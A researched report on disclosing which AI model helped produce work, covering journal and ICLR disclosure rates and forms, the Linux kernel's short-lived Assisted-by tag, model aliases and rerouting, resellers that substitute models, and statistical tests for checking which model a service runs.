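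Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a standard disclosure template containing the details that more than half of their respondents wanted. The template does not include the model. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to its 2027 conference, has an example statement with almost the same wording. The policy requires a disclosure section and lists the tasks that authors must report, including generating synthetic data, helping with proofs and interpreting results. Authors may add as much detail as they like, but one who follows the example would name neither the tool nor the model. This omission matters little if the model only polished the prose, but a model that generates synthetic data is a research instrument, and a careful author would have to give its version elsewhere in the paper.

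### How much AI writing goes undisclosed?

Disclosure is much rarer in journals than at ICLR. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose over time but was still only 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025.

To estimate how much AI text there was to disclose, He and Bu analysed 5.2 million papers, mainly their abstracts. Their statistical method treats a large group of papers as a mixture of human and AI text and finds the mixture that best fits the group's wording. It estimates the share of AI text in the group without identifying which papers used AI. Two methods based on word frequencies and a commercial detector showed similar trends. In early 2025 the estimated share of AI content was about 40 times the share of papers with a disclosure.

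He and Bu conclude that only one in 40 papers with signs of AI use disclosed it. The real gap is probably large, but there are several reasons to treat this ratio with caution:

- It compares a share of content with a share of papers, which are different quantities.
- The method can't distinguish a polished sentence from an invented one, and many journals don't require authors to disclose polishing.
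- Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can resemble AI text.
- The 76 papers are those with a disclosure in the methods or acknowledgments, so the count may have missed declarations in other places, such as Elsevier's.

A much smaller sample also suggests that disclosure is rare. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* examined 100 recent papers from selective journals and conferences and found two with a disclosure statement, one of which declared no AI use.

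A journal's AI policy seems to make little difference to how much authors use AI. The estimated share of AI text grew equally fast in journals with and without one. There is also little sign that policies prompt disclosure. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of the journals had one, so the figure could be similar even if policies had no effect. Some policies may have been too new to affect papers already under way. ICLR's much higher disclosure rate suggests that asking every author for a dedicated section works better than a rule in the submission guidelines, though its authors also work in a different field and submitted their papers later.

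### Forms that ask for more

Several groups have designed forms to replace the free-text disclosures that authors now write. GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, sorts the tasks that authors delegated to AI into broad stages and specific activities, and indicates how much human oversight each one needs. Authors who use its standard wording state that they are entirely responsible for the manuscript.

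DAISY, an online form, also starts with tasks. Authors rate how much AI contributed to six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and can add a note on what it did and where. Other fields cover the tools and their versions, the data authors entered, and how they reviewed the output. DAISY then generates a statement that authors can edit.

The Model Influence Statement from Van-Lane and colleagues has a block for each model that covers its name, version, licence, base model, documentation links and estimated carbon emissions. Authors then describe what each model contributed and may include important prompts. If they used no models, they sign a statement saying so.

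Suppose the researcher with the discharge notes also ran the finished paper through Grammarly, a writing assistant. GAIDeT would separate the data analysis from the editing. DAISY would record both activities, how much AI contributed to each, and the two tools. The Model Influence Statement would have one block for GPT-4o and another for whatever model Grammarly was running. In the Grammarly block, the researcher could answer "unknown".

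Van-Lane and colleagues let authors answer "unknown" because authors may ignore a form or make something up if it demands information they can't obtain. An honest "unknown" is better than a guess, especially since an author can name a model in good faith and be wrong about which one the provider served. But readers can't tell from "unknown" whether the vendor kept the version secret or the author never looked. A short note on where the author looked would fix this.

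Of the three, DAISY has been through a test of whether it changes what authors write. Thirty-one academics each chose a paper they had worked on and wrote a disclosure without help. They then used DAISY for the same paper. The researchers checked each statement for six details that publishers ask for:

| | Without DAISY | DAISY's automatic statement |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of details (out of six) | 1.90 | 4.42 |
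| Names the tool | 48% | 81% |
| Gives a version | 19% | 42% |
| Says where in the paper AI helped | 16% | 81% |

In the first column, fewer than one in five participants gave a version, even though the instructions had just told them that a disclosure should include the tools "and version". Most still left it out when the DAISY form had a field for it. Everyone used DAISY second, so some of the improvement may come from having already thought about the question once. The form's prompts are still the most likely explanation for most of the improvement, since many of the added details correspond directly to its fields.

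A more complete statement isn't necessarily more accurate, and the study didn't check the statements against what the authors had done. One participant first wrote that "ChatGPT (GPT-4o)" had helped with grammar. With DAISY, the same person named "ChatGPT 5.2" and added that AI had also drafted some text and helped with figures. The form may have reminded the participant of the drafting. But at least one of the two statements was wrong or incomplete about the version, and a reader who saw only the final one would have no reason to doubt it.

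A draft global standard, supported by the Committee on Publication Ethics and the publishers' association STM, among others, may settle which details scientists routinely report. The first consultation paper, the World Conference on Research Integrity's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2026), argued that if someone discovers a problem with a particular model or tool, proper disclosure lets readers work out what it means for a paper. To do that, readers need at least the model's name, and often its version.

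The second consultation, which ran from July to October 2026, did not cover either. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* that authors disclose AI use if a colleague in their field would reasonably need to know about it to understand or assess the work. They list 18 kinds of task and ask whether authors who made no substantial use of AI should have to say so. They also ask how authors should describe their checks and whether authors should report that they have kept prompts or logs. The final standard could still include the model's version, but disclosures under a standard built only from this round's topics would describe what AI did without identifying the model.

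### When nobody kept a record

Authors can fill in a disclosure form only with what they remember or can look up. At the editors' panel in August 2026, an audience member who had consulted many AI models in about a hundred exchanges wanted to know what to disclose. The AI models had helped formulate the research's statistical models, so their contribution went beyond polishing the text.

The editors disagreed about how much detail scientists should report. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* advised describing the broad pattern of AI use and not attempting an impossible reconstruction. Minge Xie agreed, saying that editors need to understand the process and AI's part in it but don't need to read a record of prompts. But Yulin Hswen of *JAMA* said the tool, version, prompts and dates are essential for evaluating and reproducing the work.

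Albert's advice is the only advice this author could still follow, but Hswen's is better for someone starting a project. Mark Glickman, who chaired the panel, gave a statistical reason to report at least roughly how many models the researcher tried. If a researcher tries many models and keeps the output that looks best, the usual calculations overstate the strength of the result, because they assume the researcher chose the analysis before seeing the outcomes. Readers can allow for this only if the paper mentions the discarded attempts. A statement such as "We consulted about ten models and chose among their suggestions" would therefore be more useful than the exact version of the model whose suggestion was used.

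### Does the author understand the work?

*When disclosure rules are not enough*, by Marcin Mirończuk, argues that even a perfect record of what the model did can't establish that authors are able to understand, justify and defend each claim in their part of a paper. Mirończuk calls this capacity "authorial warrant" and considers it the most important requirement of authorship.

The same task can be harmless or risky depending on how the researcher uses the output. A researcher might ask a model for a list of possible references, read each one and search for others independently. Mirończuk considers this routine. If the researcher instead uses the model's list to decide which studies count, the model has shaped the paper's argument, and the researcher needs to check and justify that selection. The disclosure "GPT-4o suggested references" would be true in both cases, and adding the model's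 version would not distinguish them.

Mirończuk still thinks authors should document a model's role as part of the method when it writes analysis code or generates data. His argument mainly counts against treating a detailed statement as proof of careful work, and it is strongest for writing and ideas, where readers learn least from knowing the model's version. Xie said at the panel that editors should judge a paper on its merits because they can't reliably police how much AI its authors used. An editor who doubts that an author understands a proof can ask the author to explain a step, and will learn more from the answer than from the name of the model that suggested the step.

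## Why did the Linux kernel ask for model versions and then drop the rule?

For much of 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, required contributors to publicly disclose the model version used for every AI-assisted change, in a fixed format. Few courts or publishers have such a rule. To propose a change to the kernel's code, a developer emails a patch to the maintainers in charge of that part of it. The patch's description ends with labelled lines called tags, which stay in the project's public history once a maintainer accepts the patch as a "commit".

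### The Assisted-by tag

The rule came out with Linux 7.0 in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. A contributor who had help from AI should add a line in this format:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The agent name is the product, and the tools are optional programs for analysing code. The documentation gives the example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`. Coccinelle and sparse are conventional programs. Coccinelle rewrites code that matches a pattern, and sparse looks for errors.

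Michael Bommarito (2026) followed the rule in a patch sent in April that has one tag for `Claude:claude-opus-4-6` and another for `Codex:gpt-5-4`. Readers can see that two products and two models helped, but not which model wrote which lines.

The same document allows only humans to add the "Signed-off-by" tag, which certifies the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. The person who adds it must also review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. These duties don't depend on the Assisted-by tag, so the maintainers could drop that tag and still keep them.

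A draft from November 2025 listed "Assisted-by: AI" among its bad examples, with the comment "Too vague". Developers who replied wanted to leave the tag out until the maintainers had discussed it in person. The maintainers discussed it at their annual summit in Tokyo. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, posted the new document on 23 December. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, Levin had promised to write something down without committing to enforce it.

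Enforcement started badly because the kernel's own patch-checking script flagged the tag that the documentation required, as Bart Van Assche (2026) pointed out in March 2026. Levin (2026) proposed a fix that would warn about tags in the wrong format. But the fix only checked for two pieces of text joined by a colon, so "Claude:latest" would have passed.

### Two reasons to record the version

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, asked on the mailing list why the project needed to know which assistant a contributor had used. Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, replied with two reasons remembered from the original discussions:

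- If a copyright ruling went against one model, the project could identify the commits that model might have tainted.
- If a model turned out to be prone to certain security flaws, the project could find its code in the same way.

Corbet would not "hazard a guess" about whether either would ever prove useful.

Suppose researchers found that one model often wrote code that copied incoming data without checking its size. A maintainer could easily search the commit history for that model's name, then reread the matching commits. If the flaw followed a recognisable pattern, it would also be easy to search the whole kernel for it, including untagged code, with a program such as Coccinelle. The tag would help most with mistakes that have no such pattern.

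Copyright gives a better reason to record the model. After a copyright ruling about one model, nothing in the code itself would show which commits came from that model. Linus Torvalds (2025), Linux's creator and lead developer, had argued in November that copyright questions arise with all code, whether or not tools helped to write it. That is true, but a maintainer would still need a record of the model to know which commits to examine after such a ruling.

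Either way, the search finds only commits that are tagged. Corbet counted 706 tagged commits in the first test release of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Three weeks later he reported that at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them, so some were missing even though the contributor had included them. An incomplete list is still useful for security, since each flaw found can be fixed. It would be much less reassuring after a copyright ruling, because the untagged AI code would have the same legal problem.

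### Free advertising

Brauner's *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed replacing the product and version with "LLM". Brauner complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and that nobody had explained what the project got in return. Brauner added that most people outside the core contributors didn't disclose their AI use. The final wording of the patch mentions only the advertising and the fact that the names provide "little or no useful information".

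The advertising objection has some merit, because commits are permanent and a mention in the Linux kernel is good publicity for a coding product. But the objection applies to brand names, not to identifying the model, and using a neutral code for each version would address most of it.

The complaint that the information was useless weakened the rule more, because hardly anyone argued that the information was useful. In early July Laurent Pinchart observed that nobody in the discussion seemed interested in keeping the agent's name and model. When David Hildenbrand asked whether anyone objected to dropping them, Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) took the silence to mean that nobody did.

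In an email quoted by Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026), Theodore Ts'o pointed out that some developers use unreleased products whose names may be secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, suggested that developers who had difficulty with names "make up a name". He only wanted to know whether someone had used an LLM, so that he could review the patch accordingly. A made-up name would tell him that, but it would make the tag useless for tracing.

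### What reviewers wanted to know

Even the signal was of limited use to reviewers. Hildenbrand (2026) wrote that a patch without the tag left him clueless about whether and how the sender had used an LLM, while a patch with it still left him clueless about how. An LLM that has translated the patch's description calls for a different review from one that has written all the code for someone who doesn't understand it. Several developers therefore suggested recording the purpose:

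| Date in 2026 | Wording | What a reader would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 (adopted) | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` | Product, model and other tools |
| 1 July (proposed) | `Assisted-by: LLM` | That an LLM helped |
| By 2 July (proposed) | `Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases` | That an LLM helped, and with what |
| 22 July (suggested) | `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]` | The same, in standard terms |

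The last version came from Konstantin Ryabitsev, who had found it easy to teach a coding agent to add the list of uses. That weakens the case for leaving out details to save developers effort. Hildenbrand also drafted a compromise that required a short description of the use and let contributors either write "LLM" or give the full product and version.

No wording of the rule settled how much AI help required a tag. One developer asked whether the tag was only for people who had an LLM produce a whole patch in one go, or also for those who had carefully reviewed the LLM's work. AI review raised a similar question. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the project has introduced a review bot called Sashiko, and that some maintainers run several models on each patch. Jori Koolstra had asked in July, in a thread that Stoakes later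 joined, whether patches should have tags for Sashiko too.

Brauner would have preferred to drop the disclosure requirement entirely, and Jeff Layton posted a patch to remove it, because the data was flawed and its purpose unclear. Layton suggested that contributors explain their AI use in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. This would leave room for nuance and keep the tags out of the permanent history. The reply was that a standard tag is easier to spot and search for than "vague paragraphs".

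Brauner had also said that there is little reason to store the information forever if it mostly helps during review. Reviewers need to know about AI use once, before they accept a patch. The model's version is mainly useful to investigators, who might need it years later. Because the maintainers treated the tag as an aid to reviewers, they already had little reason to include a version.

### The October decision

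About 30 kernel developers met in Prague on 8 October 2026 and agreed to drop the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). Levin, who had posted the original rule, posted a patch the next day to remove it.

The kernel project dropped the rule mainly because too few people complied. A month earlier, Constantin (2026) had pointed out in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tags could show how much of a release AI had helped with, but that nobody had published the number. The Linux news site LWN then counted 1,884 tagged commits out of 18,533 in the Linux 7.3 cycle, or about 10%. This was double the share in July, although the rise may reflect more AI use rather than better compliance. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed at the summit that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs.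 His estimate is a share of people rather than commits, so the two figures don't give a compliance rate, but they suggest that many AI-assisted patches had no tag.

Some contributors hadn't read the rule, others stayed quiet because they feared a backlash against LLM users, and few maintainers asked. Corbet told the meeting, as he had told the mailing list in July, that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Vlastimil Babka thought enforcement was hopeless, and had written in July that people could just deny using AI. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman, who had opposed removing the tag in July, now supported the change.

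Torvalds worried that many developers were ashamed to admit using AI and that a mandatory tag might scare them away from using it. When Pinchart argued that the project should state its expectations even if some people ignored them, Torvalds sarcastically told him to give up compilers and write in assembler, the low-level language that compilers let programmers avoid. Torvalds expects contributors to understand their code, whatever tools they use, and refuses to make "you can't use tools for X" rules.

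This is a good argument against banning AI, but a disclosure tag doesn't ban anything. Torvalds made a more relevant point in January: people who send in careless AI-generated patches won't label them. A rule that only conscientious developers follow does little to keep out bad code. It could still help trace flawed code to the model that helped write it, because conscientious developers can miss a model's flaws too.

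Torvalds hasn't rejected openness about AI. In November 2025 he wanted developers to say when a tool had helped with a patch and how they had used it, which is close to what the summit decided. In the week after the summit he posted ten patches of his own and said that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation and tests under his direction, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Reviewers found a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of operations running at once.

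Slashdot's headline is overstated, because maintainers still want to know how a developer made a patch. Summit participants suggested explaining this in the cover letter. A separate kernel document on generated content, which Levin's patch doesn't change, also asks contributors to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Neither the suggestion nor the document requires a model version.

The change may not be complete, as it is unclear whether the maintainers have merged Levin's patch. On 16 October, the patch had support from several prominent maintainers, but Linuxiac noted that nobody had merged it yet. Ten days later, the headline of Antipov (2026), *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат*, still described the change in the future tense.

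### Tracing code without the tag

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, criticises the decision. It predicts that when terrible defects appear, "nobody can readily determine" whether LLM-generated code introduced them. It also argues that American copyright protects only the human parts of a work, so a project that can't identify its AI-generated parts may be unable to enforce its licence.

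Both complaints are about AI in general, so "Assisted-by: LLM" would have addressed them as well as a tag with a model version would. The old tag wouldn't have fully addressed them, because it applied to a whole patch without separating the AI's lines from the human's, and a missing tag never showed that a human had written the code. But when the tag was present, it gave an investigator somewhere to start. Cover letters are a weaker substitute because an investigator would have to match each commit to its email in the public mailing list archives and then interpret what the developer had written.

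No one is known to have used the tags to trace code after a copyright ruling or a warning about one model, although researchers have used similar tags to compare coding agents. Less than ten months passed between Levin's first patch and the decision in Prague, so there was little time for such a need to arise. The kernel's experience is therefore good evidence that developers will often ignore an unenforced version rule, but very weak evidence about whether the versions would be worth having in an emergency.

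The project can still run part of that search, because commits that maintainers have already accepted keep their tags. If a court ruled against a model that developers named in 2026, the maintainers could list that year's tagged commits, but they would have no comparable list for later code.

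## Can the person who signs the work know which model produced it?

People can find the work a faulty model contributed to only if its users recorded the right model. A kernel developer who typed `claude-opus-4-6` into a tag had copied the name from a setting or a screen and could not see which model answered, and most professionals have even less information about the model they used.

When the physician in section 1 presses the button in WardDraft, the vendor's software adds its own instructions to the patient's notes and sends everything to a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The request includes a model name, but the company that receives it may run a newer model under the same name. If the vendor buys access through a reseller, the reseller can also change the model. The physician sees only a one-page summary.

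### What the screen shows

A product's name often gives no clue to the model. Doctors could not tell from the name "Nabla", for example, that OpenAI's Whisper had transcribed their visits. The vendor can also change the model without renaming the product. On 12 November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model for its Antigravity agent, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements. A disclosure that named only Antigravity would not show the change.

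Asking the chatbot what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several openly available models to identify themselves. The answers gave at most the model's family and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. Fewer than 5% of answers about size or other technical details were right. Adding the hidden instruction "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" made other companies' models much worse at identifying themselves. A vendor's instruction to a model to introduce itself as WardDraft would probably have the same effect.

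Programmers can identify the model more easily, because their tools often let them choose it. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, users of Claude Code can set either an alias or a full model name. A full name such as `claude-opus-4-6` identifies one fixed version and can be copied into a disclosure, but someone who has set an alias must look up which model it pointed to on the day they used it. Users who reach Claude through Microsoft's Foundry service enter a deployment name instead, which their own organisation may have made up.

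### Names that move

A reader can still identify the version behind an alias if the provider publishes a dated history. Google switched `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, so the alias and a date are enough to identify the model. OpenAI's `chat-latest` is harder to trace because OpenAI dates each change but describes the new model only as the latest one available in ChatGPT. Anthropic promised in its *Models overview* in 2025 to move Claude's older aliases "typically within a week" of a new release, so for several days a user could not be sure which version was answering.

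Even a model name that includes a date can be redirected to a different version. Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` on 4 April 2025, then pointed that name to a newer preview on 6 May and to the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 26 June. A researcher who ran the same script in April, May and July could have used three different versions but reported the first one each time.

Google now redirects requests for finished models to newer ones, as it does with previews, which are meant to be temporary. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and by 8 October it was sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 18 September it wrote that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice, but it gave notice for two of them on 2 November. Since 1 December, according to Releasebot, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini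 3.8 Flash, and it bills them at the newer model's rates. Someone who checks the bills might therefore notice the change before the person who signs the work does.

Rerouting keeps customers' software running, which is presumably why Google does it, but an error message would be better for disclosure. On Google Cloud, a separate service from the Gemini API, a request for a retired model typically fails, so somebody has to choose a replacement and therefore knows that the model has changed.

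The main providers promise different things about versions that are still in service:

- Anthropic keeps a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its configuration unchanged for as long as the model ID exists. Any update gets a new ID. The promise doesn't extend to the infrastructure around the model.
- OpenAI advises developers to use fixed versions, because the same instructions could work differently in, for example, the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o.
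- Google describes its stable models as ones that "usually don't change".

A fixed version eventually becomes unavailable. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require less. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that both remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, including the one in the invented discharge note, will shut down on 14 January 2027. After that date, "GPT-4o, version 2024-11-20" will still correctly identify the version used for the note, but an investigator will no longer be able to run the ward notes through it unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

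Cloud companies that resell a developer's models set their own timetables for replacing them. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reports that Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud from 9 March 2026, months before OpenAI announced the model's retirement. A hospital whose vendor used Azure could have lost GPT-4o in the spring while a hospital whose vendor used OpenAI directly kept it.

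### Routers and agents

Some products choose a model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Two lawyers who asked similar questions could get answers from different models, and the name "GPT-5" would apply to both. The discharge-summary tool in New York also switched models, but by a simple rule based on the length of the patient's record, so its operators could work out later which model it had used.

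When an agent uses several models, a disclosure that names only one may be accurate but leave out most of the work. OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, released to developers in September 2026, holds a spoken conversation while a second model does the reasoning and uses any tools. The developer can choose an OpenAI model as the second model or connect a different system. Since October, a third model, GPT-6 Luna, has been able to make quick decisions during the call. If a clinic used this setup to interview patients before their appointments, naming only GPT-Live-1 would identify the model that spoke to them but not the one that worked out what to ask about their chest pain, which might be another company's.

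The developer who built such a system can list the models in it, but identifying which one produced a given sentence is much harder because each model works on text that another has already shaped. For most purposes, a list of all the models involved is probably the best available disclosure.

### When a reseller swaps the model

In every case so far, the provider announced the change somewhere. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies resellers that may not be serving the model they advertise. These services, which the researchers call shadow APIs, offer access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the developers don't sell it, often at a discount. They don't document how they obtain that access.

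The researchers began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose published code used language models through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the same web addresses and eventually found 17 services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of the papers. Most authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

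Between September and December 2025, the team tested three of the more popular services, which they call A, E and H. Each sold the same eight models, so there were 24 combinations to check. The team used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to identify the model behind each one. The program sends a fixed set of questions, converts the answers into a point on a kind of map, and selects the known model whose point is closest.

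The fingerprint matched the wrong model in 11 of the 24 cases. In another three, it matched the right model but was unusually far from it. The statistical pattern of the resellers' answers also differed detectably from that of the official answers in 40 of 66 comparisons across several sets of questions.

These failures are unlikely to be mostly false alarms. The team tested both methods on six services of its own, three of which secretly used a different model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, which would produce about one false alarm in 24 checks.

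The fingerprints are less reliable about which model had taken the place of the advertised one, as some of the accuracy results suggest:

| Advertised model | Reseller | Closest fingerprint | Accuracy compared with the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 to 8 percentage points lower on competition mathematics |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason step by step | 39 points lower on competition mathematics |
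| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 points lower on competition mathematics |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E and H | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 47 points lower on medical exam questions |

A model as small as GLM-4-9B should not score within eight points of GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can resemble the real model on standard tests. It seems at least as likely that LLMmap, which can only identify models in its reference set, misidentified the model, or that the resellers sent different requests to different models. Not every apparent swap was a downgrade, since in four of the 11 mismatches the fingerprint indicated a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered.

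The largest drop in accuracy on medical questions occurred where the fingerprint matched the advertised model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for her. The official service answered correctly in all three attempts, while every reseller's version gave the same wrong answer each time. The researchers guess that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut short to save money. If so, a paper that relied on a reseller could have correctly disclosed the model as "Gemini 2.5 Flash" and still reported badly wrong results.

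The study looked closely at only three services, over a few months, so it can't give a failure rate for resellers in general. It provides no evidence about authorised cloud companies such as Microsoft. A hospital that buys software from an established vendor is unlikely to depend on a shadow API, but it would have to take the vendor's word for that. Paying more offers no obvious protection, since price did not predict accuracy in this small sample.

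### How to test whether two services run the same model

A tester can't look inside either service, so the usual approach is to compare what comes out. The statistical test that Zhang's team used, and that Cai and colleagues had examined a year earlier, works like this:

1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to a service known to be genuine and to the one under suspicion. Collect many answers from each, because a model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.
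2. Take two answers and count the positions at which they contain the same token, a word or piece of a word. This count measures how similar they are.
3. Work out the average similarity between pairs of genuine answers, between pairs of suspect answers, and between one genuine and one suspect answer.
4. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. If both services run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result should be close to zero.
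5. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two piles, and repeat the calculation. Do this 1,000 times to see how large the result gets by chance.

Suppose genuine answers match each other at 20 positions on average, suspect answers at 22, and mixed pairs at 15. The result is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12. If eight of the 1,000 random deals produce 12 or more, a gap this large would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time, and the tester would conclude that the services differ.

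The test reliably detects a very different model but often misses a similar one. A provider can save money by running a compressed copy, which stores the model's weights less precisely. For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found that the test detected compression less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time. A 5% detection rate is no better than chance, because the test is set to wrongly flag an honest service that often. Compression was easier to detect in larger models, but when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed copy, the detection rate again fell to about 5%.

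Other ways of comparing text have similar problems. In an earlier study, a program trained to recognise models by their writing style told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but Cai's team found that it did no better than chance when one model was a compressed copy of the other. Compression barely changes exam scores either. On a broad knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% in full and 77.84% when compressed. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

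Honest services can also fail these tests. With randomness turned off, identical models should in theory give identical answers. But when Cai's team sent 100 questions to several services running openly available models and to its own copies, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the provider questions. Passing is only weak reassurance, since Reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed both the fingerprint check and the statistical test on the same mathematics questions on which its accuracy was 40 points lower.

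Log probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each token it produced, provide stronger evidence. They can reveal many compressed copies. But the tester needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and nobody outside the developer has one if the model is closed. Providers can also withhold log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI offered them and Anthropic did not, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't support them.

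The most convincing method needs the provider's help. Some processors have a sealed area that can produce a signed statement of which software and model are running inside it. When Cai and colleagues tried this on one small model, it reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 requests running at once, although users waited about 16% longer for the first word. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and they would need a published code for the genuine model to check the statement against. The slowdown looks acceptable, so the main obstacle is that providers have to be willing to be checked.

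Running any of these tests takes hundreds of requests and some statistical skill. A research group or a large hospital's IT department could do it, but a lawyer with a filing due on Friday could not. The results would also apply only to the day of the test, and the service may have been using a different model when it drafted the brief.

### The right version in a different configuration

Even if the signer knows the exact version, that version can give different answers depending on its configuration. For example, when GPT-6.2 Astra searches the web in OpenAI's healthcare configuration, it uses a dedicated index of medical sources. Two doctors could ask GPT-6.2 Astra the same question, one with this configuration and one without, and get answers based on different sources, but their version disclosures would be identical.

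The person who signs the work often has little control over how the model is configured. The vendor writes WardDraft's instructions and chooses its effort level, and both may vary within a single piece of work. Since September 2026, developers have been able to change GPT-6 Astra's effort mid-conversation, so "high effort" might describe a memo's legal analysis but not the summary at the top.

Bugs in the surrounding software can also appear and be fixed without a change in the model's name. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 with an image-encoding bug that made them worse at understanding pictures. It fixed the bug three days later, kept both names, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. A researcher who used GPT-6 Sol to read X-rays on 23 September would need to report the date as well as the name so that readers could tell the bug was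 still present.

### What each signer can truthfully write

The safest disclosure describes what the signer did. A researcher can know that "We requested gpt-4o-2024-11-20 from OpenAI's API between 3 and 9 April 2025" is true, but whether "GPT-4o produced these results" is true also depends on what the provider did with the request. The difference rarely matters with a developer that keeps its versions fixed, but it matters a great deal with a reseller.

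| Signer | Can truthfully state today | Must get from the vendor or provider |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer using a chatbot or a legal research product | Product, date, and any model name on the screen | Version behind that name, and which model a router chose |
| Doctor using a scribe or drafting tool that the hospital bought | Product and date | Speech and language models, their versions, and the instructions |
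| Researcher using a developer's API directly | Version requested, dates, prompts and settings | Changes to the systems around the model |
| Researcher running an open model on their own computers | Model, version and full configuration | Little or nothing |

Every lawyer can therefore give the tool's name to the American judges who ask for it. A New South Wales expert who used ChatGPT may have more trouble meeting the court's requirement to state the version, and might have to write that it is unknown. Scientists who use an API can realistically complete the checklists for medical research, which may be the best argument for doing such work through an API instead of a chat window. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that researchers report the web address they used, repeat short identity checks during the study, and archive every answer with the model name returned with it.

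The doctor is the least able to find out which model was used, although other people may act on the note within hours. However careful, the physician in section 1 could not discover that GPT-4o had written the summary, let alone which version. WardDraft's vendor could record the model name it requested, the model name returned and its own instructions each time someone generates a summary. Unless the vendor passes those details on, the hospital can truthfully put only "WardDraft" on the note.

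## Does naming the model help to assign responsibility and find the affected work?

The physician who signed the discharge note in section 1 is responsible for it, whichever model wrote the draft. The clinic relied on the signature, and learning later that GPT-4o had reversed two events wouldn't change what the physician should have checked. The model's name may matter more to the companies behind WardDraft, if they have to divide the cost of the patient's injury, and to a hospital looking for other notes with the same fault.

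### What the signer owes

A signer's duty to a client, patient or court rarely depends on the software used. Rule 11 applies to an invented case from any source, and Australia's employment department demanded a refund from Deloitte without establishing which model had generated the fabricated book references.

In 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay damages, reasoning that a company is responsible for the information on its own website. That reasoning would apply whichever model produced the information.

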